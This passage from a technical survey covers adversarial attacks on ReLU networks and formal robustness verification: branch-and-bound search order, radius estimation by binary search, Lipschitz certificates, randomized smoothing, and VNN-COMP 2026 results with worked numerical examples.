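Larger budgets helped input-space attacks very little. Square Attack, with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, broke 7 of the 3,200, and FAB, with 50 restarts, broke none.

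An ablation shows which parts of BaB-Attack account for its success. For network A, the ablation used only the 20 instances where the full method found an adversarial input.

| Version | Broken on A (of 20) | Broken on B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with neighborhood search | 20 | 31 |
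| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

On network B, most of the gain came from searching around near-misses, and the guided tree search alone found only 6 of the 32. The ablation didn't include neighborhood search alone, so it's unclear how much that search depends on near-misses from the beam search. Even so, the results suggest that on hard instances, PGD often gets within a few ReLU state changes of an adversarial input.

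BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, according to conference slides by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They recommend it only for instances where faster attacks have failed, since it easily takes minutes where a gradient-based attack takes seconds.

### Moving between linear regions

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes an earlier attack that searches the same patterns without a tree. It looks for the nearest adversarial input instead of any adversarial input in a fixed ball. The attack picks a point, computes the linear region around it, and finds the point in that region closest to the original input at which another class's score reaches the original class's score. This is a convex quadratic program under ℓ2 and a linear program under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, so a solver can handle each region exactly.

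For the two-input network under ℓ2, the region with both ReLUs on gives the point (0.5, 0), at distance 0.5 from the origin. The region with only the first ReLU on gives (0.5, 0.5), at distance 0.71, and the region with both off gives no solution.

With only four regions, one can check them all. In a large network, even checking a region's neighbors is impractical, because the solution usually lies where many of the region's faces meet, and the number of neighbors there grows exponentially with the number of those faces. Croce and Hein therefore choose regions by sampling random points. Their search starts from the result of DeepFool, a fast older attack, then alternates between sampling widely around several good adversarial inputs and sampling more narrowly around the best one so far. With their settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

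They tested the method on two small MNIST networks for which a mixed-integer solver could find the true nearest adversarial input. For all 50 test images on both networks, their attack found an input at the optimal distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack's inputs were on average 2.7% and 6.9% farther away than the optimum, and about 45% farther in the worst case. The new attack took about 2 seconds per image on one network and under 0.5 seconds on the other, while their own version of the mixed-integer method took more than 1,000 seconds.

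That accuracy did not fully carry over to larger networks. On 16 of 18 networks with up to ten hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, the method's average distance was 1.3% to 9.0% shorter than Carlini-Wagner's. On individual images it sometimes did far worse, and in one case Carlini-Wagner found an adversarial input at 27% of the method's distance. Extra time helped somewhat. On one network, Croce and Hein reran the method six times on the 79 images where its result was clearly worse, starting each run from the previous answer. It then beat Carlini-Wagner on 24 of them. Unless it checks every relevant region, though, the method can't establish whether its answer is the nearest adversarial input.

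### Changing the order of the tree

A complete verifier may also find an adversarial input sooner if it searches regions in a different order. The order matters most when an adversarial input exists, because proving a ball safe still requires ruling out every region.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each open region by how likely it seems to contain one:

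score = λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · b / b_min.

Here K is the number of ReLUs in the network, b is the region's bound and b_min is the lowest bound. A more negative bound raises the score, and so does greater depth. More splits leave less error in the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative is stronger evidence of a real violation.

Suppose K = 100, λ = 0.5 and b_min = −2. A region at depth 10 with bound −1 scores 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, while one at depth 40 with bound −0.8 scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The deeper region scores higher, even though a verifier that always takes the worst bound would choose the shallower one.

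Their tool, ABONN, combines this score with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also gives some time to branches it has rarely visited. At each node it picks the child with the highest value of

score + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of regions in the parent's subtree and n the number in the child's. The second term is larger for a neglected child, and c = 0.2 sets its weight.

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, ABONN solved 397 of 552 robustness queries, compared with 230 for a version that explored the tree breadth-first and 249 for α,β-CROWN. Nearly all of the gain came from the CIFAR-10 queries.

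| Networks | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for MNIST | 216 | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| Three for CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 110 | 248 |

The comparison with α,β-CROWN may be unfair, because Fukuda and colleagues describe an eight-core machine and mention no GPU, which α,β-CROWN needs for much of its speed. Their own baseline is a fairer comparison because it uses the same bounds and splitting rule, but its breadth-first order makes it a weak one. They did not test against exploring the subproblem with the worst bound first. That order may be close to theirs in practice, since the CIFAR-10 networks have at least 4,852 ReLUs and ten extra levels of depth add only about 0.001 to the score.

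On one MNIST network where ABONN's developers separated the results by type of query, ABONN was faster on queries with an adversarial input and about as fast on safe ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, it was also faster on safe queries. The developers suspect that the new order led the splitting rule to better choices.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score in a tool called Oliva. One version always follows the highest score. The other is based on simulated annealing, in which random choices are common at first and become rarer as a "temperature" falls. When choosing between two children whose scores differ by d, it picks at random with probability e^(−d/temperature) and otherwise takes the higher score. Random choices protect against a misleading score, and the search can be rerun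 with a new random seed. On 690 queries, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing approaches on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, mainly on queries with an adversarial input. These are the largest speedups on individual queries, so typical gains are smaller.

### Searching over small sets of pixels

The tree looks different under an ℓ0 limit, which lets an attacker change only a few pixels but give them any valid value. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, so a verifier can't check them one by one.

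*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search that splits on which pixels change. Each node has a set of focus pixels and a level l. If the attacker may change k pixels, the node covers the cases in which at most k − l of the changed pixels lie outside the set. A linear bound on the margin is easy to minimize over such a node because the verifier only has to pick the l focus pixels that can lower the bound most, then the k − l pixels that can lower it most among all those remaining.

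Suppose an attacker may change two pixels of a three-pixel image. The linear bound is 8 at the original image, and changing pixels 1, 2 and 3 can lower it by up to 5, 4 and 1 respectively. For simplicity, assume the same linear bound applies at every node.

| Node | Largest reduction | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two pixels | 5 + 4 | −1 | split |
| pixel 1 and one other | 5 + 4 | −1 | split |
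| pixel 2 and one other | 4 + 5 | −1 | split |
| pixel 3 and one other | 1 + 5 | 2 | safe |
| pixels 1 and 2 | 5 + 4 | −1 | exact solver |

Only the pair of pixels 1 and 2 needs a mixed-integer solver, because the node for pixel 3 already covers the other two pairs. FocusBranch can also split a large focus set into smaller overlapping sets that together cover every case. It samples nodes at the start to estimate which level and splitting strategy will be fastest.

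With a limit of five changed pixels and 1,800 seconds per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases (87%) robust, while the strongest earlier tool proved 375. The 87% is not a certified accuracy, because the cases exclude images with known adversarial inputs within the five-pixel limit. Part of FocusBranch's gain comes from processing nodes in batches on GPUs, which the earlier tool could not do.

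FocusBranch searches its tree breadth-first because that suits large batches. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this delays reaching the deepest nodes, where the exact solver might quickly find an adversarial input. They recommend running separate attack tools first. For the networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, they ran σ-zero, a gradient-based attack designed for ℓ0, and skipped every image for which it found an adversarial input within the limit.

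### Dividing the time between attack and proof

If an attack takes *a* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, and the formal search would otherwise take *v* seconds, running the attack first saves time on average when *a* < *p*·*v*. For example, a 10-second attack before a 1,000-second search saves time on average if it succeeds on more than 1% of queries. Even a long attack is worthwhile on a network with many fragile images, but a short one is usually enough on a network trained to make proofs easy.

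De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban start with a single 10-step PGD run from a random point. Within the search tree, their verifier tests points that the relaxations produce and repeatedly runs a stronger, 500-step gradient-based attack. On harder networks, it calls a mixed-integer solver for regions with no unstable ReLUs left.

For a typical set of robustness queries, a sensible order would be:

1. Run a short PGD attack, which removes the most fragile images within seconds.
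2. Compute the bound for the whole ball and test the point where it is lowest. This settles many easy queries in either direction.
3. Run AutoAttack or PGD with restarts on the images that remain.
4. Spend most of the time on branch and bound, testing a candidate point in each region and repeating the attack now and then.
5. If the verifier runs out of time, try BaB-Attack for a few minutes.

The limit in the last step matters because most of the search time goes to failed runs. On network F, BaB-Attack broke 26 of 1,207 hard instances. If every failure used its full hour, the search took about 45 hours per success. The successful runs took 66 seconds on average, so at most two can have lasted longer than ten minutes. A ten-minute limit would have kept at least 24 of the 26 successes in about a sixth of the time.

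A search can also reuse the results of a failed attack on a related query. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's method runs a series of queries, each allowing one more pixel to change than the last. After a failed attack, it keeps the earlier pixels at the values that came closest to changing the class and varies only the new one, using 128 short PGD runs in parallel. On small networks, this shortcut accounted for most of a speedup of up to 13 times.

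## Turning yes-or-no answers into a robustness radius

The answer to a robustness query depends on the value of ε chosen in advance. A network that is safe at 0.1 may have its nearest adversarial input at 0.101 or at 0.4. A verifier can narrow down the minimum adversarial distance r* by repeating the query at different values of ε, though this takes several searches per image.

### Binary search over ε

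Perturbation balls around the same input are nested. A ball proved safe contains only safe smaller balls, so a proof for 0.1 also covers 0.05. An adversarial input at distance 0.2, on the other hand, lies in every ball of radius 0.2 or more. As ε grows, the answer therefore changes only once, at r*, and binary search can locate the change:

1. Run a gradient-based attack. The distance of the closest adversarial input it finds is the upper end of the bracket. The lower end is 0, or a radius that a fast relaxation has already certified.
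2. Query the ball whose radius is the midpoint of the bracket.
3. If the verifier proves the ball safe, raise the lower end to the midpoint.
4. If the verifier finds an adversarial input, lower the upper end to the distance of that input, which may be well below the midpoint.
5. Repeat until the bracket is narrow enough.

Each answered query at least halves the bracket. Narrowing a bracket from 0.05 to 0.20 down to a width of 0.001 takes eight queries, because seven halvings leave a width of 0.0012 and eight leave 0.0006. An attack that halves the starting bracket saves only one query, but that query may take an hour.

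In the two-input network, the point (0.6, 0.2) gives an upper end of 0.6. The lowest margin in the ball is 1 − 2ε, so the search goes as follows if the verifier always returns a point on the edge of the ball:

| ε | Lowest margin | Answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | safe | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | safe | 0.45 to 0.6 |
| 0.525 | −0.05 | adversarial input (0.525, 0) | 0.45 to 0.525 |
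| 0.4875 | 0.025 | safe | 0.4875 to 0.525 |
| 0.50625 | −0.0125 | adversarial input (0.50625, 0) | 0.4875 to 0.50625 |

The bracket converges to r* = 0.5. If the third query had returned (0.51, 0.3), the upper end would have dropped straight to 0.51.

Queries are hardest when ε is close to r*. The lowest margin is then close to zero, so the verifier needs nearly exact bounds and may have to split many times. Far below r*, the first bound often proves the ball safe, and far above it, an attack usually succeeds at once. To build a test set of hard queries for Oliva, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues ran a binary search over ε for each image to find radii at which basic branch and bound had to split.

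The hardest queries come at the end, so timeouts are common there. A timeout moves neither end of the bracket. The search can still try a smaller ball, which may be easier to prove safe, or a larger one, where an adversarial input may be easier to find. But if the verifier has certified 0.08, found an adversarial input at 0.12 and timed out at every radius it tried in between, r* could be anywhere in that range.

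The same loop works with an incomplete verifier if we treat "unknown" as a sign that the ball is too large. The final lower end is a valid certified radius, but the upper end must come from an attack. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* obtained the brackets described earlier this way. On CIFAR-10, its PGD distances were 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii. Tjeng and colleagues computed r* exactly for small MNIST networks, so they could measure how far the lower end falls short of it. Under ℓ∞, the best certified radius from the incomplete verifiers they compared was less than half of r*, averaged over 100 images, and the gap grew with depth.

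### Minimizing the distance directly

A mixed-integer solver can also look for r* in a single run. Instead of fixing ε and minimizing the margin, one makes the distance t the objective. For the two-input network:

minimize t

subject to −t ≤ x1 ≤ t, −t ≤ x2 ≤ t, y1 + y2 ≥ 1,

together with the exact encoding of both ReLUs. The condition y1 + y2 ≥ 1 requires the wrong class to at least draw level with the true one. With both ReLUs on, it becomes 2·x1 ≥ 1, so t is at least 0.5. With only the first on, it becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and the smallest t is again 0.5, at (0.5, 0.5). The pattern with only the second on is the mirror image, and with both off there is no solution. The minimum is therefore 0.5.

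Tjeng and colleagues note that the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can all serve as the objective without extra binary variables. The bounds l and u for each ReLU are harder to set because they depend on a ball whose radius is now unknown. They can be computed for a ball whose radius is the distance to an adversarial input found by an attack, since r* can't be larger than that. But if the attack found only a distant input, the bounds will be loose. Binary search can recompute the bounds for each smaller ball, but it repeats work because the balls overlap.

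Neither approach is always faster. MarabouOpt, a version of Marabou, minimizes the distance directly. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) describe it as complementary to Tjeng and colleagues' verifier because it solves more instances on some benchmarks. They chose binary search for their own measurements because it works with any verifier.

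For some inputs, a formula gives r* without any search. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) computes the distance from the input to the edge of its linear region, where some ReLU switches, and the distance to the decision boundary of the linear function that applies in that region. If the decision boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly r*. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is a certified radius.

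At the input (0.4, 0) in the two-input network, both ReLUs are on and the margin is 1 − 2·x1 = 0.2. Under ℓ∞, the distance to the boundary of a linear function is its value divided by the sum of its absolute coefficients, so the decision boundary is 0.2/2 = 0.1 away. Each ReLU receives 0.4 and switches at a distance of 0.4/2 = 0.2. The decision boundary is nearer, so r* is 0.1. At (0, 0), both ReLUs are already at their switching point, so the method certifies nothing.

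Normally trained networks have small linear regions, so the certified radii are usually too small to be useful. When training enlarged the regions, Croce and colleagues could compute the exact distance for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset.

### Measuring an attack and a defense against the true distance

In 2017, Carlini, Katz and colleagues used binary search to measure how far a leading attack fell short of the optimum, and to test whether a leading defense really moved adversarial inputs farther away. Their network was tiny even then, with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of MNIST images correctly. They trained a second copy on adversarial inputs from PGD, following Mądry and colleagues.

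They picked ten test images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each, which gave 90 cases per network and norm. In each case, the Carlini-Wagner attack supplied the upper end of the bracket, and Reluplex then narrowed the bracket to a width of 0.001. Reluplex could handle only ℓ∞, so for ℓ1 they wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. This added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, and made the search much slower.

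The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished. Distances are averages, and the last column is the average of the improvements in individual cases.

| Training | Norm | Cases solved | Carlini-Wagner distance | Proved minimum | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| On adversarial inputs | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
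| On adversarial inputs | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Excluding the second row, which rests on six cases, the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. The unsolved cases may differ. On the normally trained network under ℓ∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the solved cases but 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex had mostly solved the cases with nearby adversarial inputs.

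In many cases the attack did much worse than average, and the nearest adversarial input was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found. If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9, the nearest adversarial inputs were 21% to 47% closer. In the most extreme cases, described earlier, gradient descent started in the wrong direction for most of the target classes.

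To evaluate adversarial training as a defense, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 cases that Reluplex had solved under ℓ∞ on networks with and without it. The training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial input from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. An attack could not have established this, because a larger attack distance might only mean that the attack had become worse. The attack was about equally close to the optimum on both networks. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial input was closer after the training, by 12.8% on average.

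The researchers could not explain why Reluplex finished so many more cases on the defended network. They suspected that fewer ReLUs changed state between an image and its nearest adversarial input in the defended network, but the counts did not differ significantly between the two networks.

### Radii over a whole test set

Bosman and colleagues measured radii for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They skipped misclassified images, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. The radii came from a grid of 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, and each query had a one-hour limit.

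A binary search over 200 values should take at most eight queries. Because some queries ran out of time or memory, the searches on the training images averaged 12.7 queries, and one took 74. Bosman and colleagues also tried several radii in parallel. If the larger of two balls is safe, the query for the smaller one can stop, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. For the same reason, the query for the larger ball can stop if the smaller one contains an adversarial input. Running two queries at once cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds. Running eight at once cut it to 4,433 seconds but used more than twice as much processor time as running them one by one.

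In all but 61 of the 2,301 pairs, the search narrowed the radius to one step of the grid. Comparing networks at a single ε can mislead, because their ranking can reverse at another ε. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii did not depart significantly from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If the pattern holds, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate robustness at many values of ε. But with about 100 images per network, the statistical test could easily miss moderate departures, especially among the rare images with very small radii. The radii also did not differ significantly between training and test images.

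An image that is fragile for one network is not necessarily fragile for another. The rank correlation between two networks' radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of radii also usually differs significantly between classes, so an average over all digits can hide a class that is easier to attack.

These measurements become much less precise on harder datasets. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN on GPUs, again with an hour per query, for networks that classify CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier answered no queries for between 30% and 62% of the test images, depending on how the network was trained. For a convolutional traffic-sign network trained with PGD, every image had at least one unanswered query inside its bracket, and the average bracket was 0.048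 wide, or about 12 brightness levels.

Training on adversarial inputs generally made the search harder here, whereas it made the search easier for Reluplex in 2017. On one small MNIST network, PGD training caused 59 times as many timeouts. One possible reason is that a larger r* moves the decisive queries to larger balls, where more ReLUs are unstable, but the two experiments also used different verifiers and networks.

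### Lipschitz certificates

A network can also have a certified radius that takes no search at all. Suppose the margin is Lipschitz with constant K, which means that it never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Then

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K·‖x′ − x‖,

and the margin stays positive at every distance below m(x)/K. Once K is known, a single run of the network gives a certified radius for any input.

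The usual way to find such a K is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the two-input network under ℓ∞, moving both inputs by ε can change z1 or z2 by 2ε, so the first layer has constant 2. The ReLUs have constant 1. The margin subtracts two ReLU outputs, so the last layer also has constant 2. The product is 4, and since the margin at (0, 0) is 1, the certified radius is 0.25. The other methods give radii from their lower bounds on the margin:

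| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| Product of layer constants | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Formal search | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |

Only formal search reaches r*. Its own binary search would stop just short of 0.5, by however much tolerance the user allows.

The product is too large, and the interval bound too low, because z1 and z2 cannot both reach their extremes at once. The true Lipschitz constant of the margin is 2, which would give exactly 0.5. In a large network, finding the true constant is itself a hard search problem.

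Under ℓ2 the product happens to be exact. The first layer's weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, so the layer stretches every change by a factor of √2. The last layer's constant is also √2. Their product is 2, so the certified radius is 0.5, which is also the ℓ2 distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

Current Lipschitz methods build whole networks on this principle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices throughout. Ordinary training steps would make them non-orthogonal, and earlier methods needed a lot of extra computation to prevent this. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of a series approximate it well, and a correction after each pass through the training data removes the accumulated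 error.

LipNeXt also needed to replace convolutions, which combine neighboring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt mixes information between neighboring positions by shifting some of the channels.

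Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion, and its certified accuracy was still rising with size. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. A change of that size is very small when spread evenly over an image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so if each runs from 0 to 1, each changes by only 0.0026, less than one brightness level.

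These certificates are deterministic and take very little compute, but they are useful only for networks designed to have a small, tight constant. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the product of the layer constants usually gives a radius close to zero.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. The result is a new, averaged classifier, and the certificate applies to that one. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The averaged classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

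R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which applies smoothing to networks with learned activation functions instead of ReLUs, credits the theorem to Cohen and colleagues (2019).

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes. When the input moves a distance r, the probability of the top class falls most if the inputs of that class fill a half-space and the move leads straight out of it. It then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These two bounds are equal at r = R, so no smaller move can change the top class.

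If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, which can disagree with the original network, as the two-input example shows. With σ = 0.5, the original network classifies noisy copies of (0, 0) correctly with probability 0.788, which gives a certified radius of 0.40. At (0.45, 0), just outside this radius, the original network is still correct, with a margin of 0.1, but the averaged classifier is wrong because the original network misclassifies about 52% of the noisy copies. Conversely, an adversarial input for the original network inside the certified radius would not contradict the certificate. Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying the averaged classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

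For a real network, nobody knows pA exactly, so one estimates it from random samples and uses a lower confidence limit in its place. The upper limit for pB is then 1 minus that limit. Each image's certificate therefore has a stated chance of being wrong, commonly up to 0.1%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that allows an average of up to ten wrong certificates.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier assigns all 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, the lower bound on pA at a failure probability of 0.1% is 0.99993, which gives R = 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius takes either many more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. In the two-input network, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the certified radius from 0.40 to 0.12. Lowering σ to 0.1 would give a radius of almost 0.5 if pA were known exactly, but 100,000 samples could certify at most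 0.38.

To limit the damage from noise, current systems remove most of it before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, as the state-of-the-art denoisers, even without special training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) pairs an ImageNet diffusion model with an existing classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. A complete verifier could not feasibly search a system of that size. Certified accuracy still falls significantly as the radius grows, though more slowly with a diffusion denoiser than without one, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025).

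Other kinds of noise give certificates in other norms. Using uniform noise on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 86.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method is also almost ten times faster, because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. This complicates the comparison, because a confidence limit from samples holds for any network, whereas an approximation that overestimates pA gives too large a radius. The new certificate is therefore only as reliable as the bound on the approximation error.

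Smoothed radii are also hard to compare with those from formal search, which are mostly measured in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the radius of 0.64 from the example covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.012, or about three brightness levels. Covering eight levels, a common test for CIFAR-10 networks, would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

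## What formal search finds that gradient-based attacks miss, and at what cost

Counting the adversarial inputs an attack misses requires a formal search that has resolved every query. Tjeng and colleagues obtained the first such counts for MNIST in 2017 by running both PGD and their mixed-integer verifier on the 10,000 test images.

### PGD against exact search on MNIST

Four of their networks share one architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, and the verifier resolved every query on all four. Each network was trained to be robust at the ε used to test it. The PGD and exact-search columns give the share of images for which the network is wrong somewhere in the ball, including images it misclassifies unchanged. The last column excludes those misclassified images.

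| ε | Wrong without any change | Wrong somewhere in the ball (PGD) | Wrong somewhere in the ball (exact search) | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, formal search found adversarial inputs for 27 images that PGD missed, too few to change the estimate of the network's robustness much. At ε = 0.4, it found them for 976. The search ran on eight processor cores and took about ten hours for the network tested at ε = 0.1 and about 14 hours for the one tested at ε = 0.4. That is about 22 minutes for each extra adversarial input at ε = 0.1 and less than a minute at ε = 0.4.

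PGD missed adversarial inputs most often when the minimum adversarial distance r* was close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that a run succeeds only if the downhill path from its starting point leads to an adversarial input, and they expect fewer such starting points when adversarial inputs fill less of the ball. In the two-input network, where r* is 0.5, adversarial inputs fill 9% of the square at ε = 0.6 but only 1% at ε = 0.51. PGD still succeeds from three quarters of starting points at ε = 0.51 because the margin slopes steadily towards the adversarial inputs, though it may not in a larger network.

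PGD had only one random start per image in this analysis, so restarts would probably have found some of the adversarial inputs it missed. Even among images with the same r*, well below ε, PGD did worse on the networks trained for a larger ε.

The search also found more vulnerable images than PGD did on all seven other networks in the study, including two for CIFAR-10. On one small MNIST network, PGD showed that at least 11.51% of images were vulnerable or misclassified, and the search raised that figure to 14.36%. The true share may be higher because 16% of the queries ran out of time.

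An exact method can also find fewer adversarial inputs than an attack if its solver is slow. Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test at ε = 0.1 with two free solvers in place of Gurobi. With one, GLPK, the search established an adversarial error of only 3.50%, below PGD's 4.11%, because it timed out on almost 4% of the images.

### The 2026 competition

Both attacks and verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a more recent comparison. Each benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries, called instances. Each instance has its own time limit, and the limits in a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours.

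A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or an adversarial input, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organizers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080. Earlier editions also gave a bonus for speed, but the organizers dropped it in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each team chooses one of several equally priced cloud machines, with or without a GPU.

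The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the ball safe with CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither the attack nor the proof succeeds. It never splits a query. Ladner and colleagues explain that it is meant partly to expose benchmarks that have become too easy.

The table compares the adversarial inputs found by SuperSimple, the winner α,β-CROWN, and n2v, a Python tool that combines PGD with several ways of bounding a network's outputs.

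| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | n2v | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences, as 30 numbers each) | 1,080 | 662 | 644 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 200 | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 200 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Challenging Certified Training (photographs) | 60 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 38 | 38 | 47 |
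| SoundnessBench (artificial) | 60 | 0 | 14 | 45 |

On the first four benchmarks, the baseline, SuperSimple, missed only three of the adversarial inputs counted for the winner. It was also sometimes faster. For one image in Challenging Certified Training, it took 1.8 seconds without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN took 56 seconds with one.

Two tools can find the same number of adversarial inputs and still miss some. In the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN found adversarial inputs for the same 11 images, but Vibecheck, the verifier that came second overall, found one for a twelfth image in about four seconds. The benchmark also has other queries that no tool could answer, so more adversarial inputs may remain.

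In the regular track, which has the competition's most widely supported benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and SuperSimple found 1,007. Some of these violate properties other than robustness. The difference in proofs was much larger, with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN and 544 for SuperSimple.

Of the 175 missing counterexamples, 95 come from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved nothing. Those failures may have as much to do with unsupported networks or slow hardware as with a weak attack. Another 61 come from two artificial benchmarks, with 45 in SoundnessBench and 16 in SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas. Nine of the remaining 19 are on the ACAS Xu networks, so an attack can miss a substantial share of counterexamples even on small networks that weren't designed to resist it.

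### Training a network to hide adversarial inputs

A single additional ReLU can hide an adversarial input from PGD. Take the two-input network at ε = 0.4, where the lowest margin is 0.2 and the ball is safe. Now give it a third ReLU with input

z3 = 110·(−x1 − x2 − 0.79),

and add its output to the wrong class's score. At the corner (−0.4, −0.4), z3 is 1.1 and the margin drops to −0.1, so the corner is an adversarial input. The new ReLU is on only in a tiny triangle at that corner, which covers 1/12,800 of the square. Everywhere else it is off, and the gradient is the same as before.

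PGD with steps of 0.1 finds the corner only if it starts inside the triangle. A thousand random starts would all miss it with probability 92%. Branch and bound needs one split. The relaxation is loosest at the third ReLU, so the BaBSR rule splits there first. In the half with z3 ≥ 0, the linear bound is

m ≥ 87.1 + 109·x1 + 110·x2,

which is lowest at (−0.4, −0.4). Running the network on that point reveals the adversarial input.

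With two inputs, one could also just try all four corners. A ball with 25 inputs has 33.5 million.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains larger networks to have this property in order to test verifiers. Most benchmarks contain hard instances for which nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed. If a ball contains a planted adversarial input, any claimed proof of robustness for that ball must be wrong. Because verifiers usually run an attack first, the attack must miss the planted input for the test to reach the proof.

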